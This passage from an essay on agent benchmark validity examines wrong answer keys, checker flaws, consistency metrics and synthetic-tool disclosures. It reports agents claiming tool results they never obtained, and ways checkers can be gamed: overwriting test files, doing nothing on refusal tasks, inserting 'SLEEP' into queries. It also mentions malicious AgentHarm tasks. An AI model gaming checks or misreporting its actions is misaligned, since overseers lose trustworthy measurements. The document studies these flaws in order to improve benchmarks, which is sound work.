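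The tool and the checker are ordinary code, so they return the same output for the same input. This doesn't guarantee that the key is correct or that the agent is consistent. If the builder had typed the fee as 51 per cent instead of 15, the key would be 39.20, and the checker would reject the correct refund on every run. Even with the right fee, a language model might refund 68.00 on one attempt and 80.00 on the next.

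Benchmark builders can accidentally lose even the guarantee that the same call gets the same reply. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Many of these tools keep no records between calls and compute their replies from the arguments alone. When Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls to them, the simulator reproduced every reply except for the current dates in forecasts. But agents running at the same time shared one store of calendar events, so one agent's booking could affect whether another found a free slot at three o'clock.

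### Reliability limits prediction

The classical theory of psychological tests splits an observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the *true score*, the average an agent would get over endless repetitions of the test, and E is random error. The true score can be far from the truth about an agent's ability. An agent that a faulty key fails every time has a true score of zero. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores between agents that comes from T:

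ρ(X) = Var(T) / Var(X)

A formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman connects reliability with prediction. In the form given by *A standard for test reliability in group research*, it is:

r(X, Y) = r(T_X, T_Y) × √(ρ(X) × ρ(Y))

Here Y is some outcome outside the test, such as the share of refunds an agent gets right in a real shop. The left side is the correlation that a researcher observes, and r(T_X, T_Y) is the correlation between the two true scores. Neither that correlation nor the reliability of Y can exceed 1, so:

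r(X, Y) ≤ √ρ(X)

A deterministic checker does not remove the random error that comes from the agent. Suppose agents' true pass rates on a benchmark average about 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each attempt passes with a probability equal to the agent's true rate. With 200 tasks, the random error in one run has a standard deviation of about 3.24 points. The reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between agents, is 10² / (10² + 3.24²) ≈ 0.90, so the score cannot correlate above 0.95 with anything else. With 20 tasks, the error is about 10.25 points, the reliability is 0.49, and the highest possible correlation is 0.70.

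The formula gives only the maximum possible correlation. A checker that scored agents by the number of letters in their names would be perfectly reliable, so its maximum correlation with success in real shops would be 1, but the actual correlation would be close to zero. According to *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, a test reaches the maximum only if the outcome is the test's own true score, and predictive correlations are usually far lower.

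The bound is consistent with the earlier point that very similar tasks can make a test less valid. The same article attributes the apparent conflict to Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability that rises as the items on a test correlate more strongly with each other. Alpha is usually lower than the reliability itself, so a refund benchmark with varied tasks can have a low alpha and still give nearly the same scores when someone repeats it.

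### A wrong key and a rebuilt one

Gurram's study shows how far wrong a repeatable test can go. Its benchmark has 2,300 tasks. In most of them, agents check forecasts, book events, look up invented patients or order products, and in 100 they answer general-knowledge questions. The study covers 13 agents and 33,583 recorded episodes, or traces. Each task file could hold a short reference text and a list of correct tool calls, either of which might serve as an answer key.

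The reference texts described the task instead of answering it, for example "Event deleted" or "Weather analysis for Mumbai". In the main test sample, none of the 356 non-empty references contained a value that was not already in the request. A judge comparing an answer with such a text could not tell whether the agent had reported the right temperature, or had looked it up at all.

The answer key's stored calls contradicted the request in 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could verify, or 38%. The program that generated the tasks often drew separate random values for the request and the key, so a customer might ask about one product while the key listed another. The program also ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock".

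Gurram wrote a new checker, the validator, which computes the answer key from the request. It looks up anything else it needs in the simulator, such as which of two products is cheaper. Scoring uses no language model. An episode passes if the agent made every required call, used the right arguments, made the right changes to the records, and reported only values that the correct tool results support.

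With the rebuilt key, the models' combined accuracy was 46.8%. When Gurram went back to using the stored calls as the key, accuracy fell to 27.5%, but the models' ranking barely changed. The Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. The wrong key affected the models roughly alike, so it distorted their measured accuracy far more than their ranking.

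Text matching distorted the ranking more. An earlier version of the study accepted any answer that shared an opening phrase, or one of a few longer words, with the reference text. This rule is as deterministic as the validator, but their rankings on the same episodes had a correlation of only 0.14. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% by text matching and 5.6% by the validator.

That model ran no tool in 94% of these episodes. It tended to write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the episode without running the call. In about half of the episodes, the model claimed a result or an action that no tool had produced. Text matching passed many of these answers because they mentioned the right city or event. The 5.6% is correct for this model in this harness, but another interface might change it considerably. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, called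 tools in 61% of episodes here and in 93.5% when Gurram used that model's built-in tool-call format.

The choice of checker also changed the result of Gurram's experiment on how much one wrong argument harms an agent. Gurram intercepted the first tool call of an episode and replaced one value with another valid one, such as Manchester with London. The agent then continued from the reply to the altered call. It could not reject the argument and could only notice that the reply concerned the wrong city. Gurram paired each of 1,085 altered episodes from seven models with an unaltered episode that used the same model and task.

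| Checker | Errors without the swap | Errors with the swap | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| Majority of three language-model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
| Text matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 |

The judges saw only the descriptive references and marked most answers wrong even without the swap, so few answers could change from right to wrong. The 95% confidence interval for their estimate runs from −0.2 to 5.6, so a researcher relying on the judges might have concluded that wrong arguments do little harm. Wrong arguments even appeared to help under text matching, because an answer about the wrong city can still share words with the reference.

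Part of the 22 points comes from a validator rule that fails any episode in which the agent never repeats the call with the right argument, whatever the final answer says. Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, 157 broke this rule. But in 135 of those, the answer also contained values that the correct tool result did not support, so most of these agents did give the user bad information.

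Gemini-2.0-Flash showed a rise of only 0.6 points, but it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered episodes, so there was usually no call to corrupt. Two earlier versions of the paper wrongly described the missing calls as resistance to bad input, reporting that the model "rejected" 95% of the wrong arguments.

Gurram has withdrawn several other claims from those versions. One was that an error propagates with a probability of about 0.62, a figure from a method that turned out not to measure propagation. Another was that a simple monitoring program reduced false answers from every model that called tools. The program makes an agent abstain after warning signs such as repeated tool errors. On GPT-4o-mini, it had appeared to cut the share of wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%, but abstaining at random equally often would have cut it to 37.1%. When the validator was used for scoring, abstaining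 at random did better than the program.

These mistakes all occurred on a largely deterministic benchmark. Determinism made them easier to correct, because Gurram could replay the tools and rescore the old episodes without running new ones. Three human annotators agreed closely with each other, but the replayed tool results supported the validator in 16 of its 18 disagreements with their majority, so the annotators alone would not have been enough.

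Gurram, an independent researcher working alone, wrote the validator while inspecting some of the data it later scored. The harness also hid the exact format of the tools' arguments. When Gurram revealed it, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unaltered tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the error rates are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison between checkers depends less on the models' age, because each checker scored the same episodes.

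Wrong keys also turn up in widely used benchmarks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks when they tested agents for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, because an earlier audit had found errors in those tasks, including wrong keys and ambiguous instructions. The agents were significantly more accurate on the other 26, and their confidence matched their results better, since an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

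### A correct key that the checker ignores

A benchmark can have a perfect answer key but a checker that never uses it. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download every page of invented trade records, retry when the service fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest. A fixed seed generates the records, so the correct set is known exactly.

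The original checker awarded up to 100 points by fixed rules. It scored correctness by comparing the number of submitted records with the number in the agent's own report. It scored robustness by looking for a log entry about retrying a failed request. It never compared the records with the correct set.

The researchers tested this checker on prepared submissions, which it scored from 0 to 1. The correct records scored 0.987, and so did invented records with a consistent report. An empty file with a tidy report and log scored 0.648. Pairing the correct records with a contradictory report lowered their score by 0.398.

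They replaced these rules with the F1 score, which compares the submission with the correct records:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of submitted records that are correct, and R is the share of the correct records that the agent submitted. The invented set scores 0 and the correct set scores 1.

That did not fix the benchmark, because the original harness still handled most of the task. It retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched the remaining pages and submitted the result. On the published leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, and the leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5. Zhang and colleagues then ran seven models on a deduplication task, in the original harness and in one that left all these decisions to the model. They scored every episode with both checkers.

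| Who does the work | Scores by the original rules | Scores by F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | 0.987 for all seven models | 1.000 for all seven models |
| The model | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

The F1 scores in the top row are accurate, since all seven submissions were correct and byte-for-byte identical. But they don't measure anything about the models, because the harness had produced the records. In the bottom row, under the original rules, Llama-3.3-70B still scored 0.523 though it submitted no correct records, and GPT-5 scored only 0.768 though it submitted every correct record.

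The original checker also affected the result of testing a preregistered hypothesis that steadily increasing faults would harm agents more than constant faults of the same average severity. For GPT-5, the original rules produced a small but statistically significant effect of 0.011. F1 scores on the same episodes hardly differed, so the effect came from parts of the rules unrelated to whether the data were correct.

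The comparison used one task and five seeds for each combination, and it covers a narrow kind of work. The model-run harness also requires the model to write out the whole set of records, so a score of zero may mean that the model made sensible decisions but failed to write out the records correctly. These limits do not affect the case against the original checker, because a single invented submission with a near-perfect score is enough to show that the checker does not measure correctness.

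Other benchmarks passed similar tests. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted one database change in a successful τ-bench episode, the score dropped from 1 to 0. A wrong answer had the same effect. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which compares calls with a specification, the checker accepted the correct call in all 400 cases and rejected every corrupted one. But switching among the four harnesses that come with τ-bench changed one model's average score by up to 0.267. With 15 tasks per combination and one attempt at each, much of that difference could be chance.

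### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, name these two kinds of fault. A benchmark has *outcome validity* if a passing verdict means that the agent completed the task, which ComtradeBench's original checker could not ensure. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. ComtradeBench's original harness failed this condition because a script could do as well as a leading model. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, set a related condition, that success must require the intended ability under the test's actual rules and resources.

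Zhu and colleagues turned the two ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. Some items cover the set-up, including whether the environment is clean before each task and whether the agent can reach the answers. The items for checkers that compare database states cover whether the key allows for every state a successful agent could produce, whether the comparison includes records the agent should leave alone, and whether a trivial change could pass. Another section covers how builders report their results and known weaknesses.

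They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to estimate how much some of the faults mattered:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Leaving the database unchanged passes the impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
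| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Overestimates correct programs by about 31 points |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the builders wrote the checks | Underestimates one agent by 28 points |

The τ-bench result is the most relevant to synthetic databases. Some of its customers ask for things that airline policy forbids, such as a change to a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty messages also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The answer key is correct for these tasks, and the comparison works as the builders intended, but checking the final database cannot show whether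 the agent correctly refused the request or never responded to it.

WorkBench has the same weakness to a lesser degree. An agent that did nothing would pass the 122 tasks that call for no change and score about 18%. GPT-4's 43% looks less impressive against that baseline. Benchmark builders can easily report such a baseline and can also require evidence that the agent looked up the relevant policy or explained its refusal.

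A deterministic rule can also test for the wrong event. CVE-Bench asks agents to break into vulnerable websites, and one attack makes the database pause by executing a SLEEP command. The benchmark's checker searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

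Replacing fixed scoring rules with a language model introduces different errors. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a plain-language summary of the checklist project, describes a WebArena task that asked for the duration of a route. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" when the correct answer was 63 minutes. The model judging it accepted the answer, though adding the two numbers and comparing the sum with 63 would have caught the mistake.

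Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults, but the researchers chose well-known benchmarks, so this count does not show how common such faults are in general. The effects also range from a few points on WebArena to the whole score on SWE-Lancer. The definition of task validity is an ideal, because an agent that can handle a refund but succeeds only six times in ten will sometimes fail even a perfectly designed task. A single attempt therefore cannot show whether the agent has the ability.

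### Agents that vary on identical tasks

Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by giving six models 19 office tasks with ten deterministic simulated tools. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 1,140 attempts in total. The *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was 1.0.

Yagubyan compared every pair of attempts at a task by the same model. One measure looks only at the names of the tools and the order of the calls:

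similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

If one attempt fetches an order, calculates a refund and issues it, and another skips the calculation, the two sequences differ by one edit. The longer sequence has three calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The other measure, consistency, divides the number of arguments that two calls share by the number of distinct arguments across both. Two refund calls that name the same order but different amounts share one of three distinct arguments, so their consistency is 0.33.

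On average, the sequences had a similarity of 0.87 and the arguments a consistency of 0.69. The agents usually followed the same procedure but filled in the details differently. Many of the differences were harmless, such as writing "alice" instead of "Alice" in a search that ignores capitalization. The agents completed 77.1% of attempts correctly. Where a model's sequences were most alike, 90.2% of its attempts were correct, compared with 61.2% where they varied more. Argument consistency did not significantly predict success.

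Yagubyan suggests using similar sequences as a sign of reliability when no key is available. The scoring method weakens the case for this. An attempt counted as correct only if the agent called all the required tools, so leaving one out lowers both the similarity and the success rate. An agent that makes the same mistake every time would also look highly reliable. With only three or four tasks of each type, the study gives a rough picture of the variation.

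An agent may not repeat itself exactly even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always chooses the most likely next word. Computers round their results, so the order in which a server adds numbers can change the last digits. That order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two possible words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and this may change the rest of the episode. In Gurram's study, two sets of GPT-4o-mini runs with the same setup at temperature 0 received different verdicts on about 15% of tasks.

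Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, τ-bench and a set of general research tasks called GAIA. They used temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it. If p is an agent's success rate on one task, their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on each task and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. The models' scores were low on both benchmarks, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

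For users who need an agent to succeed every time, the usual measure is *pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to Yao and colleagues, who built τ-bench. If attempts are independent and the agent's success rate on task t is p_t, then:

pass^k = average over tasks of (p_t)^k

Suppose an agent succeeds every time on half of its tasks and 60% of the time on the other half. Its mean success rate is 0.80, but its *pass^4*, the probability that all four attempts at a task succeed, is 0.5 × 1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.56. Other agents with the same mean can have quite different pass^4 scores. The table also shows *pass@4*, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds.

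| Success rates on the tasks | Mean | pass^4 | pass@4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every task | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.998 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 on half, 0.6 on half | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 1.0 on four fifths, 0 on the rest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works may prefer the agent in the top row. A shop that runs the same routine every night would prefer the agent in the bottom row, since staff can handle the fifth of the tasks that the agent can't do. Kimi-K3 passed 58.8% of E-Bench tasks in all three attempts, which is an estimate of its pass^3.

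If each customer brings a task drawn at random, each of the three agents has a 0.80⁴ chance, or about 0.41, of successfully serving four customers in a row. This chance is easy to confuse with pass^4, but the two are different.

If a wrong answer key makes a competent agent fail a task on every attempt, the task lowers the agent's mean score and pass^k but counts as perfectly consistent. This may help explain why accuracy rose but consistency did not reliably improve when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks.

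## What declaring a benchmark synthetic settles

Correcting the answer key of a benchmark set in an invented shop does not make the shop real. Many builders openly state that their benchmark's tasks, data or tools are synthetic, a statement called a *declaration* here. Builders make declarations for different purposes, and the purpose affects how much evidence they still need to provide.

### A virtue, a limitation or a proxy

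Some builders present synthetic tools as an advantage. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* compares ways for an *orchestrator*, the program that directs an agent's steps, to recover from tool faults. The orchestrator can retry a failed call, start again with a new plan, or identify the kind of fault and choose a repair to match, which the researchers call "self-healing". They tested these methods on 100 synthetic tasks and chose simulated tools so that the timing of faults and the criteria for success would be reproducible across methods. With a live payment service, one method might have run into an outage that another missed. Self-healing completed 98.8% of its runs, compared with 94.5% for retrying.

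In this study, the seed that determines each fault depends on the method as well as the task, so two methods face faults at the same rate but not necessarily the same faults. With 1,800 runs per method, this probably matters little for a gap of 4.3 points.

Other builders declare a limitation. Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues (2026) write in the abstract of *AdvPlan-Bench* that the benchmark "provides no evidence about real-world decision quality". It tests plans for one side of a conflict against counter-plans from an opponent. Its 150 synthetic scenarios come from five templates, including air defence and humanitarian evacuation.

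A builder can also describe the score as a *proxy*, a stand-in for something harder to measure. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, with three variants of each. In one task, a user wants to order a forged passport. The agent's synthetic dark-web search tool returns the same two invented addresses whenever the query contains "passport", and otherwise returns nothing. The researchers write that synthetic tools make the tasks "easier and less realistic", so the tasks are proxies for harm and do not directly show that an agent has harmful abilities.

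Presenting a synthetic benchmark as a proxy requires more evidence than listing its synthetic design as a limitation. Kapanova and colleagues tell readers not to draw conclusions about real decisions, so they need no evidence for such conclusions. Andriushchenko and colleagues invite a conclusion about harm, so they need a reason to think that the score tracks harm. For refusals, the reason is fairly good, because the user's request is just as malicious whether the tools are real or synthetic. For completed tasks, it is weaker. An agent that emails the right invented address has shown that it can use the result of one tool call in the next, but not that it could find a real forger.

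### One limitation under two headings

Researchers usually list a study's limitations in a section on threats to validity, but they disagree about which kind of validity synthetic data threatens. Kapanova and colleagues say the main threat to their construct validity is that they evaluate synthetic traces rather than the behaviour of deployed planners. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, lists synthetic cases under external validity.

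Santos studied how to divide a decision about value added tax (VAT) among agents, for sales within and between European countries. Each case requires five decisions: what kind of product it is, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether the product is exempt, and whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller (the *reverse charge*). Santos gave 40 synthetic cases to a single agent and to orchestrated set-ups with one, two, three or five workers.

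*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* splits the limitation between construct validity, where it discusses success criteria that are simpler than real users' goals, and external validity, where it discusses synthetic tasks and simulated tools.

The heading a limitation appears under matters to readers, because only a threat to construct validity puts the measurement itself in doubt. The right heading depends on what the builder calls the score. If the score is called "refund handling", the lack of lying customers is a gap in the measure, but if it is called "refunds for honest customers", that lack only limits how far the result extends. A builder can therefore move a limitation from one heading to the other by renaming the score, without changing any tasks.

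### The argument from disclosure

A builder who has declared a benchmark synthetic might argue that no further evidence is necessary:

1. A study has to answer only for what it claims.
2. This study states that its tasks are synthetic.
3. A study that states this claims nothing about real use.
4. It therefore owes no evidence about real use.

It is true that a study answers only for its claims, and Mook's defence of artificial experiments relies on the same idea. But a modest claim also needs evidence. AdvPlan-Bench calculates a plan's quality q from its effectiveness e, cost c and risk r, then compares the two sides:

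q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r

BLUE's advantage = (q_BLUE − q_RED + 2) / 4

When RED could pick the best of eight counter-plans instead of having one, BLUE's average advantage fell from 0.518 to 0.486. Kapanova and colleagues conclude that a stronger opponent can change how good a plan looks. However, BLUE's plan stayed the same, and RED picked the counter-plan with the highest q, which raised RED's average quality from 0.163 to 0.288. A quarter of that rise is 0.031, which accounts for the whole fall apart from rounding.

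The scoring formula would produce the same result for any set of plans of unequal quality, whoever wrote them. The declaration is accurate, but we would learn little about planning agents from this result even if the scenarios were real.

All four studies state that their tasks, cases or tools are synthetic, but only one does so in its abstract, and many readers don't read past the abstract.

| Study | What the title names | What the abstract says about the setting |
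|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | The harmfulness of LLM agents | Nothing about synthetic tools |
| *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* | Reliable tool-augmented LLM systems | A "controlled" benchmark, without the word "synthetic" |
| Santos | Dividing VAT determination among LLM agents, as a pilot | A "bounded" task with a fixed rule set, without the word "synthetic" |
| Kapanova and colleagues | Structured plan-generation agents | Synthetic scenarios and no evidence about real decisions |

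Even a prominent declaration may cover only part of what is artificial. The abstract of *AdvPlan-Bench* mentions an "offline LLM-policy" baseline and a "three-rater" study with agreement of 0.978. Later, the paper explains that a deterministic program stands in for the language model and that the raters are three scoring programs. No reported result comes from a live model. A reader who knows the scenarios are synthetic could still assume that real models wrote the plans and people rated them.

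The self-healing study has a similar gap. Its main experiment, which produced the 98.8% and 94.5% success rates, replaces the language model with a deterministic program. The study also compared three recovery methods with a live model, and all 90 runs succeeded. The title's "Large Language Model Systems" therefore describes the method's intended use, but the difference in success rates appeared only in the experiment without a language model.

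The weakest premise is that a study with synthetic tasks claims nothing about real use. Calling the tasks synthetic describes the method, but the study's title, abstract and conclusions can make claims that go well beyond it. Andriushchenko and colleagues plainly mean their results to matter outside the test, since they motivate their benchmark with the risk that people will misuse agents and report that leading models are "surprisingly compliant" with malicious requests.

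Kapanova and colleagues needed only one clause in their abstract to rule out conclusions about real decisions. Builders can fairly defend leaving such a caveat out of a title by saying that titles have to be short and that specialists know how agent benchmarks work, but this defence is less convincing for an abstract.

### What readers need to discount a score

A better defence is that disclosure lets readers adjust for the problem themselves. If they know that the shop is invented, they can trust its scores less. But the word "synthetic" alone doesn't tell them which way to adjust. Let s be the success rate in the test, r the success rate in real use, and b the difference:

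b = s − r

A synthetic test can make b positive or negative. WorkBench's small, tidy mailboxes probably made its tasks easier than real ones, while its strict format for tool calls lowered GPT-4's score. To discount a result, readers need to know which feature is missing and whether its absence raises or lowers the score.

If the builder of the invented shop states that its customers never lie, and that lying customers would cause more failures, readers know that b is positive. A score of 75% is then an upper limit on success in real shops, as long as no other difference works in the opposite direction. If real customers also answer follow-up questions that the test leaves unanswered, b could be positive or negative, so 75% is no longer an upper limit. Readers would then need a rough idea of the size of each effect.

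Santos almost provides what readers need. One deterministic rule engine generates both the cases and their answers, so each of the five decisions has an unambiguous label. Santos warns that this shared origin can inflate accuracy, because a model's answers may match surface patterns in the engine's output rather than the logic of VAT. For example, if the engine used the word "medical" in the description of every exempt product and no other, an agent could identify all the exemptions by looking for that word. It would then make mistakes on real invoices that describe the same products differently.

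Santos puts this warning under external validity, but it fits construct validity better, because spotting a word is a different ability from applying tax rules and would raise scores within the test itself. Santos also says the cases underrepresent some features of real invoices, including malformed inputs, ambiguous product descriptions and out-of-date registration data. Most of these would presumably make the task harder, so underrepresenting them would raise scores, as the shared origin would.

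A shared origin can also hide errors. If the rule engine wrongly treated an exempt product as taxable, the cases and the key would still agree. Santos checked a sample of the labels by hand against the written rules, which can catch a programming error but not a mistake in the rules themselves. In Gurram's benchmark, by contrast, contradictions between request and key revealed the wrong keys.

A study that compares agents needs to know how much their errors differ, not just the direction of the errors. If agents A and B have errors b_A and b_B, the measured gap between them is wrong by b_A − b_B. In Santos's study, accuracy was 0.72 with one worker under the orchestrator, 0.83 with two or three, and 0.77 with five. If the shared origin inflated all of these equally, the gaps would be correct. If workers who see a whole case can exploit more patterns than workers who see part of it, the gaps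 would be wrong, and Santos's warning doesn't include an estimate of how much. The study also had only 40 cases, and none of its four main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* gives readers enough information to tell which way its comparison is probably biased. The researchers admit that they wrote the tasks and faults themselves and may unintentionally have aligned them with their own recovery method. That method has a repair for each of the seven kinds of fault they injected, such as fetching fresh documents when the retrieved ones are stale. Real services may produce faults that these repairs don't cover, which would reduce the advantage of self-healing. The 4.3-point lead is therefore probably too large, although readers can't tell by how much.

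Whether an overstated score errs on the side of caution depends on how the score is used. AgentHarm's easy tools may overstate what a malicious user could achieve, in which case a developer who relies on the score will take too many precautions. But if a shop tests its agent with easy customers and the score overstates how well the agent handles refunds, the owner will take too few precautions.

Builders can disclose only the simplifications they know about. AdvPlan-Bench originally stored a "framing" for each scenario, such as one favourable to BLUE, but the program that generated the plans never used it. Kapanova and colleagues discovered this when changing the framing had exactly zero effect. Without that test, they might have reported in good faith that plans are robust to framing. Zhu and colleagues found that all ten benchmarks they checked fell short on reporting, which suggests that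 readers often lack the information they need.

### Telling the reader and telling the agent

A benchmark's paper can disclose a simplification to readers without disclosing it to the agent, which sees only its instructions, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, September 2026) audited tools for such discrepancies. Under its rule, a simplification is "benign exactly when it is advertised". Developers' code comments do not count as advertising, because the agent never reads them.

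The audit's clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. According to the audit, the benchmark's paper explains that read requests reach the database but write requests do not. The harness checks only that a write request is in a readable format, then returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully", although no code changes the record. An agent that reads the record back to check its work will not find its entry. It may try again or report that the system has failed.

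The checker accepts the same success message from the harness as evidence that a write took place. It grades each write from the request the agent sent and never looks for the new entry in the patient's record. Of MedAgentBench's 300 tasks, 150 require a write, and the 12 models in its paper succeeded on between 0% and 71.33% of these. The scores show how often a model sent the expected content, which is useful to know about a clinical agent, but they don't show that any agent updated a record.

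Bellibatlu and colleagues focus on what the agent reads because the test measures the agent's behaviour, which depends on that text. Their rule also makes repairs easier, since a builder can resolve a discrepancy by changing either the tool or its description to match the other.

The rule covers less than the word "benign" suggests. If the refund tool's description says that every refund succeeds at once, the agent has been told what to expect, but the benchmark still leaves out delayed and rejected payments. The score could then be a poor measure of refund handling even though the tool works as described. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their rule to the agent's side of the measurement and excluding the question of whether a score measures what its name says.

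Telling the agent that the benchmark is synthetic can also change what the test measures. A message such as "write accepted but not performed" would be accurate but would also reveal that no real patient's record is affected. Performing the write in the simulated database avoids that problem.

### One tool, checked step by step

Bellibatlu and colleagues turn each tool's description into an *executable contract*, a list of conditions that a program can check. The program records the state of a fresh copy of the environment, calls the tool and records the state again. One example is `refuel_data`, which adds mobile data to a customer's phone line in tau2-bench, a benchmark from the same family as τ-bench.

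1. The tool's description states that "Line status must be Active" and that the tool raises an error if a check fails.
2. The auditors translate this into a condition: if the line is not active, the tool must return an error and change nothing.
3. The program searches the database for a line that breaks the requirement and finds L1009, a suspended line that belongs to customer C1003.
4. It calls the tool to add 40 GB to that line.
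5. The tool reports success. The line's extra data goes from 0 to 40 GB, and a draft bill for $80.00 appears.
6. The auditors read the code and find that it contains the check, but only as a comment, so the check never runs.

The defect can affect scores only if an agent tries to add data to an inactive line. Bellibatlu and colleagues looked for this in tau2-bench's *reference solutions*, the sequences of calls that the builders supply as correct. In the full set of 2,285 telecom tasks, 1,120 have a reference solution that uses the tool, and none uses it on an inactive line. The reference solutions for the airline tasks also don't trigger tau2-bench's other defect, which leaves seats taken after an agent cancels a booking.

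The auditors then modified the 1,120 telecom solutions to suspend the line, add the data and reactivate the line. The benchmark's checker passed all of them with the original tool but failed all of them after the auditors restored the missing check, because the tool then refused to add the data. On these paths, the checker therefore gives credit for adding data to a suspended line, which is forbidden.

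This shows that the defect can change a verdict, but not that it has changed any published score. The auditors chose the paths to trigger the defect and did not measure how often agents take them. The modified solutions are also fixed sequences, so they can't respond to the error from the repaired tool. A live agent could read the error, reactivate the line and try again.

### How common such discrepancies are

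The main audit covered 34 tools that change data, or are supposed to, in four benchmarks. It found seven defective tools, along with the MedAgentBench checker's reliance on the success message. Six of the seven contradict something the agent can read:

| Benchmark and tool | What the agent can read | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench, writing to a record | The write succeeded | Changes nothing |
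| tau2-bench, adding mobile data | The line must be active | Adds data to suspended lines and bills for it |
| AgentDojo, updating a scheduled payment | The agent can change whether the payment recurs | Ignores a request to stop it recurring, then reports an update |
| AgentDojo, reserving a rental car | The reservation includes an end time | Confirms the end time but does not store it |
| AgentDojo, inviting someone to Slack | The invitation goes to an email address | Never uses the address |
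| MM-ToolSandbox, browsing a payment app | The agent can choose the sort order | Ignores the choice |

The seventh is the tau2-bench tool that leaves seats taken after a cancellation. A developer noted in a log message that this part was unfinished, but agents never see the message.

The auditors included MedAgentBench and tau2-bench because they already knew of defects in them, and they chose some of the other tools for the same reason, so seven out of 34 is not an estimate of how common such defects are.

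The auditors report a rate only for AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. They wrote contracts for all 25 of its state-changing tools, and at least five of the tools do not match their descriptions. The auditors found one of the five in a set of 12 tools they had chosen before examining any of them. This tool cancels a calendar event. According to its description, the event will no longer appear in the calendar, but the tool only marks it as cancelled, and the tools for listing and searching events still return it.

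The true number for AgentDojo could be higher. Three of the 25 tools crashed the auditors' program, so it could not test them fully. The other 17 passed, but the program caught only 11 of the 51 defects that the auditors planted in real tools. The contract covered most of the defects it missed, but none of the test calls triggered them.

The number could also be lower if someone reads the descriptions less literally. A builder might argue that a simulated Slack doesn't need to send email, and that a tool only needs to add the new member. The auditors compared two separately written sets of contracts, which matched on 98 of 99 comparisons. But language models from a single family wrote both sets, so the result doesn't show that people would read the descriptions the same way.

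## What calculator and lookup tasks measure

Even if every tool in the invented shop works as described and the answer key is right, a check of the final database does not show whether the agent used the calculator. An agent that issues the correct refund of 68.00 passes whether it sent 80.00 × 0.15 to the calculator or did the multiplication itself. It does have to look up the price of the order, because it cannot work that out itself.

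### The parts of a tool task

The refund task draws on at least five abilities, and an agent can fail at any one of them.

| Part | What the refund needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing to call | Looking up the order | Guessing the price |
| Writing the arguments | Passing the right order number | Fetching another customer's order |
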